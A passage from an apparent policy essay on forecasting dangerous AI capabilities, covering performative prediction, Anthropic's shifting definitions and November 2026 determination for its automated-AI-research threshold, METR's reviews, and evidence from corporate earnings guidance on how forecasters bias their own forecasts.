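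Crawford and Sobel found that listeners do better when the two sides' preferences are closer. In this example, a company that wanted officials to be wrong by only one month could credibly tell them which of five ranges its forecast fell in, while one that wanted them to be wrong by 12 months could credibly tell them nothing. A vague filing may therefore contain about as much information as officials could believe, and requiring percentiles wouldn't necessarily add any. Crawford and Sobel's model only partly fits the Code's forecasts, because companies must give reasons that officials can check, and the AI Act allows fines for misleading the Commission.

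### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can also fail because people believe it. Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change people's behaviour and so make itself wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction's influence on its own outcome performativity. If an app predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to it and the prediction fails. If a website predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) warns against treating performativity as another name for Goodhart's law. In the traffic example, the forecaster can be honest and the drivers may have no interest in whether the forecast is right.

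In the 1950s, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true if the forecaster allows for the reaction. Suppose that the chance of a major AI-assisted cyberattack next year is 40% if nobody expects one, and that a published forecast p makes people improve their defences, so that the chance becomes

R(p) = 0.4 − 0.6p

If the forecaster publishes 40%, the chance falls to 16% and the forecast is much too high, whereas publishing 25% makes the chance 25%. A forecast that matches the chance it produces always exists if R, the chance as a function of the published forecast, stays between 0 and 1 and has no jumps.

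But publishing 40% is more useful here because it prevents more attacks, even though it is less accurate. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved more generally that accurate prediction is always possible even when forecasts influence the outcome, but that the resulting predictions are often undesirable. A regulator that graded forecasts of harm by their accuracy could therefore punish the warnings that prevented the most harm.

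Forecasts of capability are less likely than forecasts of harm to be made wrong by the precautions they prompt. Identity checks, monitoring and protection against theft limit who can use a dangerous ability, but the model still has it. If an early forecast persuades a company to build these safeguards, the model can still cross the threshold on the predicted date but do less harm.

A forecast could change the date it predicts. A company might respond to an early forecast by pausing training or removing dangerous material from the training data, which would delay the ability or prevent it. If the company defines the threshold partly by expected harm, as Google does, safeguards can also affect the date. An early forecast could also bring the date forward by attracting investment that pays for more chips.

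A strict rule can even make an accurate forecast impossible. Suppose a model is 10 months from a threshold, and the regulator halts training for 20 months whenever a company forecasts less than 12. If the company forecasts less than 12 months, the halt means the model reaches the threshold in 30. If it forecasts 12 or more, there is no halt and the model reaches the threshold in 10. No forecast can come true, because the regulator's response changes abruptly at 12 months. A gradual response, such as more frequent tests as the date approaches, would avoid this.

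Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also point out that, under performativity, a forecaster can be accurate either by learning more about the world or by steering the world towards the forecast. Unlike weather forecasters, AI developers can do both, because they can change the pace of development.

### Would anyone bother?

Companies may have little reason to do any of this. The Code sets no penalty for a wrong forecast, the AI Office may be the only outside reader, and companies may describe their plans as subject to change. A company that can file an honest date and revise it a year later may not think a false one is worth the trouble. Many staff would also object to filing a false date, and some might report it.

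The model partly supports this reply. If only the value of reassurance falls to a tenth, the delay and the visible miss do too. But the distortion depends on b relative to a and c, and a rule without penalties or checks lowers a and c too. If all three fall to a tenth, the company still reports 18 months and announces the threshold three months late. Removing the penalty makes forecasts more honest only if it weakens the motive to distort them more than it weakens the motive to avoid getting caught.

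Anthropic's experience is a reason to doubt that the motive would disappear. Karnofsky felt the pressure under a policy the company had written for itself, because crossing a threshold implied costly safeguards. His account is about risk assessments rather than dated forecasts, and the company has since dropped the commitments that caused most of the trouble. Companies' profit forecasts provide a longer record of what happens when investors, rather than a regulator, impose the consequences.

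Even if companies do bias their forecasts by a few months, the bias would be small compared with an honest error of a year or more. It could still matter when officials average several companies' forecasts, because averaging partly cancels out honest errors but not a bias the companies share. The larger danger is that companies could change how they define and test for their thresholds, which would also affect when the safeguards arrive.

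## What happened when an expectation itself could trigger a threshold?

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research because of what it expected from future models. This is the closest real example of a company whose own expectation has consequences. It was not the kind of forecast the EU Code asks for, because Anthropic's policy is voluntary and the statement gave no date or probability.

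### What the threshold requires

Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has four conditions:

1. Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress in overall AI capabilities.
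2. The rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
3. It must be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
4. If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

The words "or expect" address the problem of lead time. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that by the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind it is already done.

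But "expect" is as undefined as the EU Code's "reasonably foresee", and Anthropic doesn't say over what period it applies. If its staff saw a 40% chance of a doubling within a year and a 90% chance within three, they could reasonably say either that they expect it or that they don't.

### Why doubling turns 9 into 81

In a footnote, Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. If a developer normally trains with 3 times as much computing power each year and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient, the yearly "effective scaleup" is 9×. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9 = 81×, not 18×.

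If computing power still grows only 3×, algorithms have to supply the other 27×, which is three normal years of improvement (3 × 3 × 3) in one. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to achieve this. She works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic. Her simple model gives researchers' labour and computing power for experiments equal weight, so for algorithms to improve 3 times as fast, labour must be 9 times as productive, the square of 3. She raises her guess to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

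Under the same model, much depends on what has to double. If AI only doubled researchers' productivity, algorithms would improve √2, or about 1.4, times as fast. The yearly scale-up would be 3 × 3^1.4, or about 14×, and overall progress would be only 1.2 times as fast.

### Three definitions in five months

The first version of the current policy was ambiguous on exactly this point. Anthropic changed the definition twice after that.

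| Version | Date in 2026 | Definition of the acceleration | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | AI compresses two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one | Part of a complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April | The doubling must be in overall AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity | Readers had pointed out the ambiguity |
| 3.2 and 3.3 | 29 April and 26 May | No announced change | None |
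| 3.4 | 8 July | Steady or slowing progress doesn't count, even if AI makes it much faster than it would otherwise be | Such a trend may simply continue instead of accelerating |

Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the latest on 2 December.

On its policy page, Anthropic described the April revisions as minor and said they did not significantly change the substance. In the policy's changelog, however, it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this definition. For anyone who had read version 3.0 the other way, the required speed-up rose from about 1.2 to 2 under the model above.

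Invented numbers can illustrate the July change. Suppose that growth in computing power slows to 1.5× a year, and that researchers without AI would make algorithms 2× as efficient each year, for total progress of 3×. With AI, they make algorithms 6× as efficient, for a total of 9×. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, because 9× is two years of 3× growth in one year. But 9× was also the normal rate before growth in computing power slowed, so nobody would observe any acceleration. Anthropic decided that this shouldn't count, and said that the threshold, meant to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", had "proven difficult to operationalize".

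Both changes ruled out a reading under which Anthropic would have met the threshold sooner. The second took effect only a week before 15 July, and Anthropic's next risk report covered its models up to that date. METR later judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, any of the leading developers would "modify their threshold or find some other way to ignore this event". He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, since otherwise they would never write strict ones, but he wants a much higher bar for doing so when a model is about to cross one. He also expects companies to act if a model is plainly dangerous but doesn't meet the threshold's definition.

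Mowshowitz didn't object to the new definition for AI research, which he called "harder to parse but fine". The July text let Anthropic meet the threshold on expectation alone, which it did four months later. A company trying to avoid the threshold would have had good reason to remove the wording that allowed this.

### What Anthropic has to do

Meeting the threshold doesn't require a pause. Anthropic plans to complete ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, assess its models' alignment systematically, and get better at defeating its own safeguards than its outside bounty hunters are. It will report on this work and have at least one outside expert review the reports. Security strong enough to resist the most capable states is only a recommendation for the whole industry.

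Anthropic promises to delay development in some circumstances, including when it has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. This condition is hard to meet while rivals are close behind.

The policy requires a full external review when a risk report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that outsiders can't judge its conclusions. The reviewers receive an almost complete copy and have 30 days to comment publicly, including on whether Anthropic's redactions were justified.

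This rule does not clearly cover a threshold that is met by expectation. A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the threshold, but the November determination was about future models and Anthropic's overall pace. A day earlier, Anthropic had said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Read literally, the rule might not apply to a report on existing models. The separate plan to have reports reviewed once the threshold is met should fill this gap, but it lacks the rule's details about access and deadlines.

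### What the reviewers found

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument in May and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic's evidence included a survey of its staff about their use of Opus 4.6. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it.

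METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the report depended heavily on non-public evidence, such as internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report.

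Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered both ways of meeting the threshold. For the first, Mowshowitz describes a test of whether models can find the causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. The best internal model scored 62.8%, and Anthropic put the score needed to replace its research staff at 85%. An outsider with several such scores could have extrapolated when a model would reach that level.

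The public and private versions of Anthropic's report differed in how firmly they said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research. The public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

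Using the footnote's numbers, a factor of 1.97 would give a yearly scale-up of about 76× instead of 81×, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements. Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate but left out the doubt that mattered most to a reader, which is a mild form of shading. METR didn't say the conclusion was wrong. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

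That discussion was mainly about what Anthropic had observed. A company that estimated its pace was almost double and rising would seem to "expect" a doubling too. Anthropic had some reasons not to treat the threshold as met in August, since it thought its estimate was probably too high and was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up. But because the policy sets no time frame for the expectation, Anthropic could treat the threshold as unmet in August and met in November without any change in the wording.

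METR published its review of the August report on 5 November, together with its broader assessment of Anthropic's progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, on an index combining many tests, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because it tunes its models less to such tests than its rivals do.

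METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Readers can't check the 80% guess because, METR disclosed, "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster.

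The next day, Cotra concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her summary of the rule compared current progress with the fastest rate before AI contributed much. The policy's other baseline, the rate of progress without AI, is harder to double. If AI caused 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, progress without AI would have risen to about 1.2, and the actual rate would be only about 1.6 times that. Given METR's uncertainty, this doesn't prove Cotra wrong, but it shows how two people could read the same report and disagree about whether Anthropic had observed the threshold being met. The threshold is easier to meet through an expectation, because the rate only has to reach double later.

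### Three filings in fifteen days

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Its statements about the threshold appeared in successive versions of its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before such a sale. Zinner compared the first version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with two amendments.

| Date | What Anthropic said |
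|---|---|
| 26 October, first S-1 | It "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its development until afterwards |
| 2 November, first amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had failed to notice an acceleration in time in the past |
| 9 November, Mythos 5.2 system card | This model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November, second amendment | It has "made a determination that we have met this threshold" |

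The determination rested on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. Anthropic also dropped an earlier sentence, "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold." The statements of 9 and 10 November are consistent, because the first is about one model and the second is about the direction of Anthropic's research.

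Anthropic didn't say in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Nobody will be able to tell whether the expectation was accurate, because Anthropic gave no date by which the doubling should appear.

### The Roadmap's moving dates

Anthropic documents its targets much better. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) sets dated goals for the company's own safety work and logs each change with a reason. For example, Anthropic planned to finish the first phase of its ambitious security projects by 15 May 2026. Ten days before the deadline, it moved the date to 30 September so that the same people could work on a broader set of security improvements. It also doubted that isolated computer networks would be practical within one to two years, "when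 powerful AI may be developed". On 19 October, it reported that it had "broadly achieved" the goals, though it had mostly set aside the physical security controls.

Other goals no longer have deadlines. After completing a report on data retention, Anthropic decided not to set a further deadline because it thought its internal processes would provide enough pressure. It retired its alignment goal in October, partly because an extra check of its training data had found nothing that existing reviews missed. One new goal is almost impossible to miss unless Anthropic does nothing, because it requires the company to publish, by 15 January 2027, either a proposal on controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to.

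Moved targets are poor evidence of forecasting skill, but a reader can see the old date, the new date and the reason for the change. Anthropic has provided less information than this about its expectation for AI research.

The Roadmap also contains something close to a dated capability forecast. In its October version, Anthropic thought it "plausible, as soon as early 2027" that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams, which is how the policy summarises this threshold. The determination came at least seven weeks before early 2027. If the determination is enough to meet the threshold, then the threshold was met before the earliest date Anthropic had named, but the date may still turn out to be right if the expected models have to arrive first.

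Anthropic expected to have achieved most of its safety goals by the time the threshold was met. When it made the determination, it had finished its project on defeating its own safeguards, in which its automated system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons. But the "eyes on everything" goal was not due until 1 January 2027, and the broader security improvements were not due until 1 July. Declaring the threshold met on the basis of an expectation gave early notice, but some of the safeguards were not yet ready.

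### Candour, outside pressure or investors?

There is some evidence that Anthropic was being candid. It could have waited for conclusive test results. It also told investors that it had missed an earlier acceleration, an embarrassing admission about its ability to monitor its own work. Mowshowitz credits the August report with revealing much that Anthropic didn't have to. But candour doesn't easily explain why the public version of that report sounded more certain than the private one, or why the determination appeared in a securities filing without the forecasts behind it.

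The timing suggests that METR influenced Anthropic. METR's staff worked at Anthropic until 29 October, the wording of the S-1 changed four days later, and the determination came five days after METR published. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's reports, so it must have seen the findings before the public did. Relying on expectation also let Anthropic accept that the threshold was met without conceding that its models had crossed it in July. But Anthropic's staff had access to the same data and may have reached the same view without pressure. Both explanations can be true, since an outside reviewer can change a company's mind with evidence as well as the prospect of bad publicity.

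The appeal to investors is harder to judge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI. On that reading, meeting the threshold is a sign that the plan is working. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing, relays TechCrunch's warning that an S-1 is both disclosure and marketing. But Anthropic placed the statement among the risks and warned that people might lose sight of parts of its work. Its lawyers also had reason to disclose a known risk before a share sale. And Anthropic didn't say how much acceleration it expected, which a company trying to excite investors probably would have done.

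Whatever the motive, the determination mostly committed Anthropic to work it had already scheduled, because the company had dropped its implied promise to pause. The case shows that a company may declare a threshold met on expectation when doing so has few consequences. It is almost no evidence of what Anthropic would have declared if it had then had to stop training.

The most useful missing evidence is Anthropic's own forecasts. Zinner reports that METR listed "forecasts of metrics for future models" among the material it could not describe because of redactions. Dated copies would show when Anthropic first expected a doubling. If that was in October, the company disclosed its view within weeks, but if it was in June, the August report left out an expectation that already met the policy's definition.

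## What did earnings guidance do to company behaviour?

Earnings guidance is a company's public forecast of its own profits, usually for the next quarter or year. The record of past guidance is the closest large body of evidence on how a capability forecast might affect the company that makes it. In both cases, the forecasters know more than their audience and partly control the result, and outsiders react to the gap between forecast and outcome. Thousands of earnings forecasts can already be checked against actual results, which is not true of capability forecasts.

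Investors judge a company's profits mainly against the forecasts of analysts, who work for banks and brokers and rely on companies for much of their information. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed executives for *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005), and 81% said their companies guided analysts to some degree. In a 2007 summary of their research, Houston, Lev and Tucker reported that this guidance was more accurate than analysts' own forecasts in 70% of cases.

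Managers can easily exploit earnings guidance by lowering analysts' expectations. Suppose analysts expect profits of $1.10 a share and managers privately expect $1.05. If the managers say nothing, the company will miss the forecast by 5 cents. If they guide analysts down to $1.02, the company will beat the forecast by 3 cents with the same profits.

### Guiding analysts down

In a 2002 study of American companies from 1993 to 1997, Dawn Matsumoto found that managers avoided disappointing the market both by adjusting their reported profits and by lowering expectations beforehand. *Earnings Guidance and Managerial Myopia* (Cheng, Subramanyam and Zhang, 2005) summarises her study.

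*The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2004) tracked analysts' forecasts from 1984 to 2001. Throughout the period, forecasts started too high and fell as the earnings announcement approached, but they did not fall far enough for the typical company to beat the final forecast until the 1990s, when it did so by about a cent a share. By then, executives were receiving much more of their pay in stock options, and a 1991 rule change let them sell the shares as soon as they exercised an option. Both changes gave them more to gain from a high share price just after an announcement.

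The pattern was stronger when executives and directors were about to sell shares, as expected if that was the motive. Across 53,653 company-quarters, companies met or beat the last forecast 66% of the time when these insiders were net sellers in the following 20 trading days, and 54% of the time otherwise. When the forecast at the start of a quarter was too high, analysts lowered it enough for the company to meet or beat it in 27% of cases with insider selling and 21% without.

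Richardson and colleagues could not observe what managers told analysts, and insiders may sell simply because good results have raised the price. The companies whose insiders sold were also larger and more profitable. The gap is smaller after adjusting for these and other differences. In a regression covering forecasts throughout the quarter, the odds of a beatable forecast were about 1.4 times as high for companies whose insiders sold.

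Much of this guidance was private until October 2000, when Regulation Fair Disclosure stopped American companies from briefing selected analysts. *Expectations Management* (Versano and Trueman, 2013) models a manager who can issue both private and public forecasts. In the model, the manager biases the private forecast downwards and the public one upwards, so that investors suspect less downward bias. A company's public forecast may therefore differ from its private one, even if the company appears candid.

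### Changing the business to fit the number

Lowering expectations misleads investors without changing the business, but managers can also change the business itself. Graham and colleagues asked 401 financial executives what their companies might do if they were about to miss a profit target near the end of a quarter.

| Possible response | Share of executives who agreed |
|---|---|
| Cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance | 80% |
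| Delay a new project, even at a small cost in value | 55% |
| Record revenue now instead of next quarter, if either is justified | 40% |
| Offer customers incentives to buy this quarter | 39% |
| Change accounting assumptions | 8% |

The executives were ten times as willing to cut useful spending as to change accounting assumptions. One explained that auditors can second-guess a company's accounting but can't easily challenge an ordinary business decision. The survey took place soon after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, so executives may also have been reluctant to admit to accounting tricks. But other evidence shows that after the scandals, American companies did rely less on accounting adjustments to meet analysts' forecasts and more on guiding the forecasts down.

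In another question, the executives could invest in a project that would return 16% a year when their company's cost of capital was 12%. If the project would leave profits exactly at the analysts' forecast, they put their chance of accepting it at 80% on average. If it would push profits 10 cents a share below the forecast, the chance fell to 59%. The drop was from 81% to 64% at companies that gave little guidance and from 79% to 56% at those that gave a lot. Guidance may therefore add to the pressure to meet forecasts, but most of that pressure exists without it. These are answers to hypothetical questions, and only about one in ten of the executives approached took part.

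Cheng and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in company accounts from 2001 to 2003. They compared 309 "dedicated guiders", which gave guidance in almost 10 of the 12 quarters on average, with 340 companies that gave it about once or never. After allowing for industry, size, growth prospects and other differences, the dedicated guiders spent over a tenth less on research and development than the other group, a gap equal to 0.68% of their total assets. Their profits also grew more slowly.

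The dedicated guiders were better at meeting forecasts. At the start of a quarter, they were on course to meet or beat the analysts' forecast 50% of the time, compared with 53% for the other companies. By the time they announced their profits, they had met or beaten the latest forecast 86% of the time, compared with 75% for the others. In a later version of the paper, Cheng and Subramanyam (2010) concluded that the dedicated guiders lowered expectations and cut research spending to meet forecasts.

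### Evidence that guidance does little harm

*Short-term earnings guidance and accrual-based earnings management* (Call, Chen and colleagues, 2013) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It matched companies that gave quarterly guidance with similar companies that didn't, and measured how far each company's accounting estimates departed from what its business would predict, a common sign of manipulation. The departures were smaller at companies that gave guidance, and smaller at those that gave it regularly than at those that gave it occasionally. Even when companies were about to raise money from investors, and so had an unusually strong reason to flatter their accounts, guidance was associated with either no difference or less manipulation.

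Earnings guidance may discourage companies from manipulating their profits. A manager who has already brought expectations into line with likely profits has less need to adjust the reported figure. A series of forecasts also gives shareholders something to check the accounts against, which makes manipulation riskier.

This result is compatible with cuts to research, because Call and colleagues mainly studied accounting manipulation, which the surveyed executives said they avoided. But in a supplementary test they also found less manipulation through real business decisions. *Is Earnings Guidance Associated with Less Firm Innovation?* (Chen, Huang and Lao, 2015) found that companies that gave guidance later had more patents, and more citations to those patents, than similar companies that didn't. Lower research spending need not mean less innovation, because spending measures only what a company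 puts in.

According to Call and colleagues, a 1999 study by Ron Kasznik found that companies whose profits were falling short of their own annual forecasts used accounting choices to raise the profits they reported. If only a few companies are in that position at any time, guidance could reduce manipulation on average and still cause it where accurate reporting would be most awkward.

Recent work mostly suggests that earnings guidance does little long-term harm. *Are Critics Right About Quarterly Earnings Guidance?* (Quinto, 2020) found that companies that gave quarterly guidance were more likely to meet expectations and used more short-term language, but found no damage to their long-term performance.

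Researchers also disagree about whether investors notice when a company cuts research to meet a target. Tong and Zhang, in *Do Capital Markets Punish Managerial Myopia?*, found that investors do notice and penalise the company, and that the penalty is larger where investors are more sophisticated. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (2026) instead links such cuts to better long-run performance, and interprets them as a way for companies to show their strength. If that is right, some cuts that appear to sacrifice a company's future are a costly but accurate signal of its strength.

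### What happened when companies stopped

If guidance makes managers cut long-term investment, companies that stop giving it should invest more. *To Guide or Not to Guide?* (Houston, Lev and Tucker, 2008) tested this by comparing 222 companies that stopped quarterly guidance between 2002 and early 2005 with 676 that continued. It found no appreciable increase in research or capital spending among the companies that stopped, apart from tentative signs of more research in one subgroup.

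Most companies that stopped giving guidance had falling profits and worsening prospects, and had often missed analysts' forecasts. Afterwards they published less information about the future and fewer analysts followed them. The remaining analysts disagreed more and made larger forecasting errors.

*Is Silence Golden?* (Chen, Matsumoto and Rajgopal, 2006) studied 96 companies that had announced they were giving up quarterly guidance. Many said they wanted investors to think about the long run, but these companies too had usually been performing badly. Investors apparently treated the decision as bad news, often correctly. Shares fell by an average of 4.8% over the three days around the announcement, and fell most at the companies that later performed worst.

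As in the other study, analysts' forecasts became less accurate. But the number of analysts didn't fall, and companies put more information in their press releases. Houston and colleagues attribute some of the difference to having included companies that stopped giving guidance without announcing it. They also coded the content of forward-looking statements from several sources, while Chen and colleagues counted words in press releases, and a longer release can easily contain less information.

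A company may stop issuing forecasts without having anything to hide. *Management Guidance Withdrawals During the Pandemic* (2021), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, distinguishes these earlier cases from the early months of the pandemic in 2020, when about 40% of the S&P 500 withdrew their forecasts. Because so many companies couldn't predict their earnings, a withdrawal was much weaker evidence about any one of them.

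### Who chooses to guide?

American companies choose whether to give guidance, so those that do differ from those that don't in ways that also affect their spending and accounts. Suppose, for example, that mature companies spend 5% of their assets on research and young ones spend 10%, whether or not they give guidance. If 80% of the companies that give guidance are mature, compared with half of those that don't, the first group will spend 6% on average and the second 7.5%. A researcher who couldn't tell mature companies from young ones would wrongly conclude that guidance cuts research spending by a fifth.

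Cheng and colleagues found the largest gap in healthcare, where dedicated guiders spent 9% of their assets on research and the low-guidance group spent 24%. The low-guidance group may have included young biotechnology companies with no profits to forecast. The controls for size and growth should remove some of this difference, but they can't account for factors the data don't measure. Research-heavy companies also may not generally avoid guidance. Zicklin School of Business' *Do Investment Managers Need Eyeglasses?* describes work by the accounting researcher Dube, who found that uncertainty from research spending was associated with more quarterly forecasts.

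Selection can also make guidance look better than it is. Companies with steady profits find guidance easy to give and have little reason to manipulate their accounts. Call and colleagues tried to remove this effect by matching companies on profitability, predictability and other traits, but researchers can match only on traits they can observe. No database records whether managers are honest, and honest managers might both forecast openly and keep clean accounts.

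The studies of companies that stopped giving guidance have the advantage of comparing each company with its own past. But a company with falling profits may have no money for extra research, so its research spending could stay flat even if stopping had relieved some pressure.

*Quarterly earnings guidance and real earnings management* (García Osma, Guillamón Saorín and Mercado, 2022) came closer to a natural experiment, using American companies from 2003 to 2017. When a brokerage cuts staff, some companies lose an analyst for reasons unrelated to their own performance, and some of them respond with more guidance to keep investors' attention. This extra guidance reduced the manipulation of earnings through business decisions, such as overproduction and cuts in spending. In several tests, guidance by the comparison companies was associated with more manipulation. Guidance also looked harmful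 among companies that guided infrequently, forecast good news or were under strong pressure over profits.

The purpose of the guidance may explain much of the disagreement. Guidance seems to discipline managers when it is meant to inform investors, but seems to go with distortion when it is meant to produce a favourable comparison. García Osma and colleagues concede that they can't entirely rule out selection, since companies still choose how to respond when they lose an analyst.

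The companies that matter most in judging the effect of compulsory forecasts are those that would never have volunteered one. The American studies provide little evidence about them, and Call and colleagues state that their findings "cannot speak to the effect of any regulatory requirement". Japan's near-compulsory forecasts offer a more direct test.

### The American safe harbour

American law makes it safer to publish a forecast that may be wrong. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives public companies a "safe harbour", which protects them from many private lawsuits over forward-looking statements. Public quarterly guidance became more common after the Act passed. The securities regulator can still bring its own cases, and the safe harbour doesn't cover false statements about the past or present.

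A company can qualify in either of two main ways. The first is to label the statement as forward-looking and attach "meaningful cautionary statements" that identify important reasons why the result could differ. A general remark that the future is uncertain is not enough. For instance, a drug company that forecasts sales while waiting for a regulator's approval should mention that the approval might not come. A warning that something might go wrong is also a poor defence if the company knows it has already gone wrong.

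Even without adequate warnings, the company is protected unless the person suing proves that it made the forecast knowing it was false or misleading, not just carelessly. Because the statute joins the two protections with "or", several federal appeals courts have held that adequate warnings protect even a forecast that executives knew was false.

The safe harbour excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, when investors have little history by which to judge the company. It therefore wouldn't cover what Anthropic said in its 2026 filing about expecting faster AI progress, though courts can protect forecasts with specific warnings under an older doctrine. The statute also doesn't require companies to update their forecasts, whereas the EU Code requires signatories to keep their frameworks up to date.

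The protection for honest mistakes would suit capability forecasts, since an honest developer can easily be wrong by a year. But the protection for well-worded warnings would let a developer safely file a date it didn't believe by adding a careful list of uncertainties. The Code already asks for such a list, which should help officials understand a forecast without excusing a dishonest one.

### From profits to dangerous capabilities

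Each of the main findings has a plausible counterpart among AI developers, but none carries over exactly.

| Finding about profit forecasts | Possible counterpart | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts start too rosy and end up beatable | A developer files a distant date and brings it closer as the event approaches | Profits have a known announcement date, and a threshold doesn't |
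| Managers cut research to meet a target | A developer postpones training or tests to fit its date | Postponing a dangerous ability may benefit the public |
| Troubled companies stop giving guidance | A developer files a vaguer range or leaves the Code | A signatory can't openly stop forecasting and remain in compliance |
| Regular guiders manipulate their accounts less | Frequent updates leave a developer less room to mislead | Companies report profits quarterly, but may update a framework only once a year |

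The equivalent of the walk-down would be hard to spot in a record of final forecasts. Suppose a developer privately expects to cross a threshold in January 2030. In January 2027 it forecasts January 2032. A year later it revises the date to January 2031, then to July 2030, and in December 2029 to the following month. Its last forecast is almost perfect, but its first gave a date two years too late. If the necessary security takes three years to build, only the first forecast could have prompted the developer to start in time.

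Executives in the survey preferred distorting business decisions, which an auditor couldn't challenge, to distorting the accounts. Officials would find it just as hard to challenge a developer's decision to run a test in June instead of March. This supports the earlier model, in which harsher grading of forecasts did not shorten the average hidden delay.

Investors see a company's results every quarter, so they can learn its habits. If it always beats its guidance by a cent, it will have done so 12 times in three years, and investors can allow for that. An AI developer might file forecasts for three years before any threshold is crossed, and then decide for itself whether that has happened. Outside auditors check a company's annual accounts under rules the company didn't write, but many companies still forecast "adjusted" profits, leaving out whichever costs they choose. Developers have much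 more freedom because they write their own thresholds.

Earnings forecasts and capability forecasts differ most in how their audiences react to errors. Shareholders are pleased when profits exceed a forecast, so a manager who wants to please them forecasts low. A developer forecasting a dangerous capability could have reason to err in either direction, depending on how officials react. If officials react mainly when a model crosses a threshold sooner than forecast, a cautious developer will forecast an early date, which gives the public more warning. If officials react mainly to the forecast date itself, by asking why safeguards aren't ready, the developer will prefer a late one. The research on guidance suggests that companies will adapt to whatever reaction they expect, but it doesn't show which reaction regulators will choose.

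The pressure may also be weaker for AI companies. Quinto cites evidence that chief executives whose guidance proves inaccurate are more likely to lose their jobs and earn less. Few boards would dismiss an AI company's chief executive because its models reached a biological capability threshold a year later than the company had confidentially told a regulator.

Investors may even welcome an early date for a capability such as automating research. A developer trying to impress them would then predict too much too soon, as analysts do at the start of the year.

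## What happens when forecasts are compulsory and checked?

American companies can stop forecasting their profits if they find it awkward. Japanese listed companies, banks with large trading businesses and governments that write budgets have much less choice, and outsiders can later compare their forecasts with what happened. All three have still produced biased forecasts, and the direction of the bias depends largely on which mistakes hurt the forecaster.

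### Japanese profit forecasts

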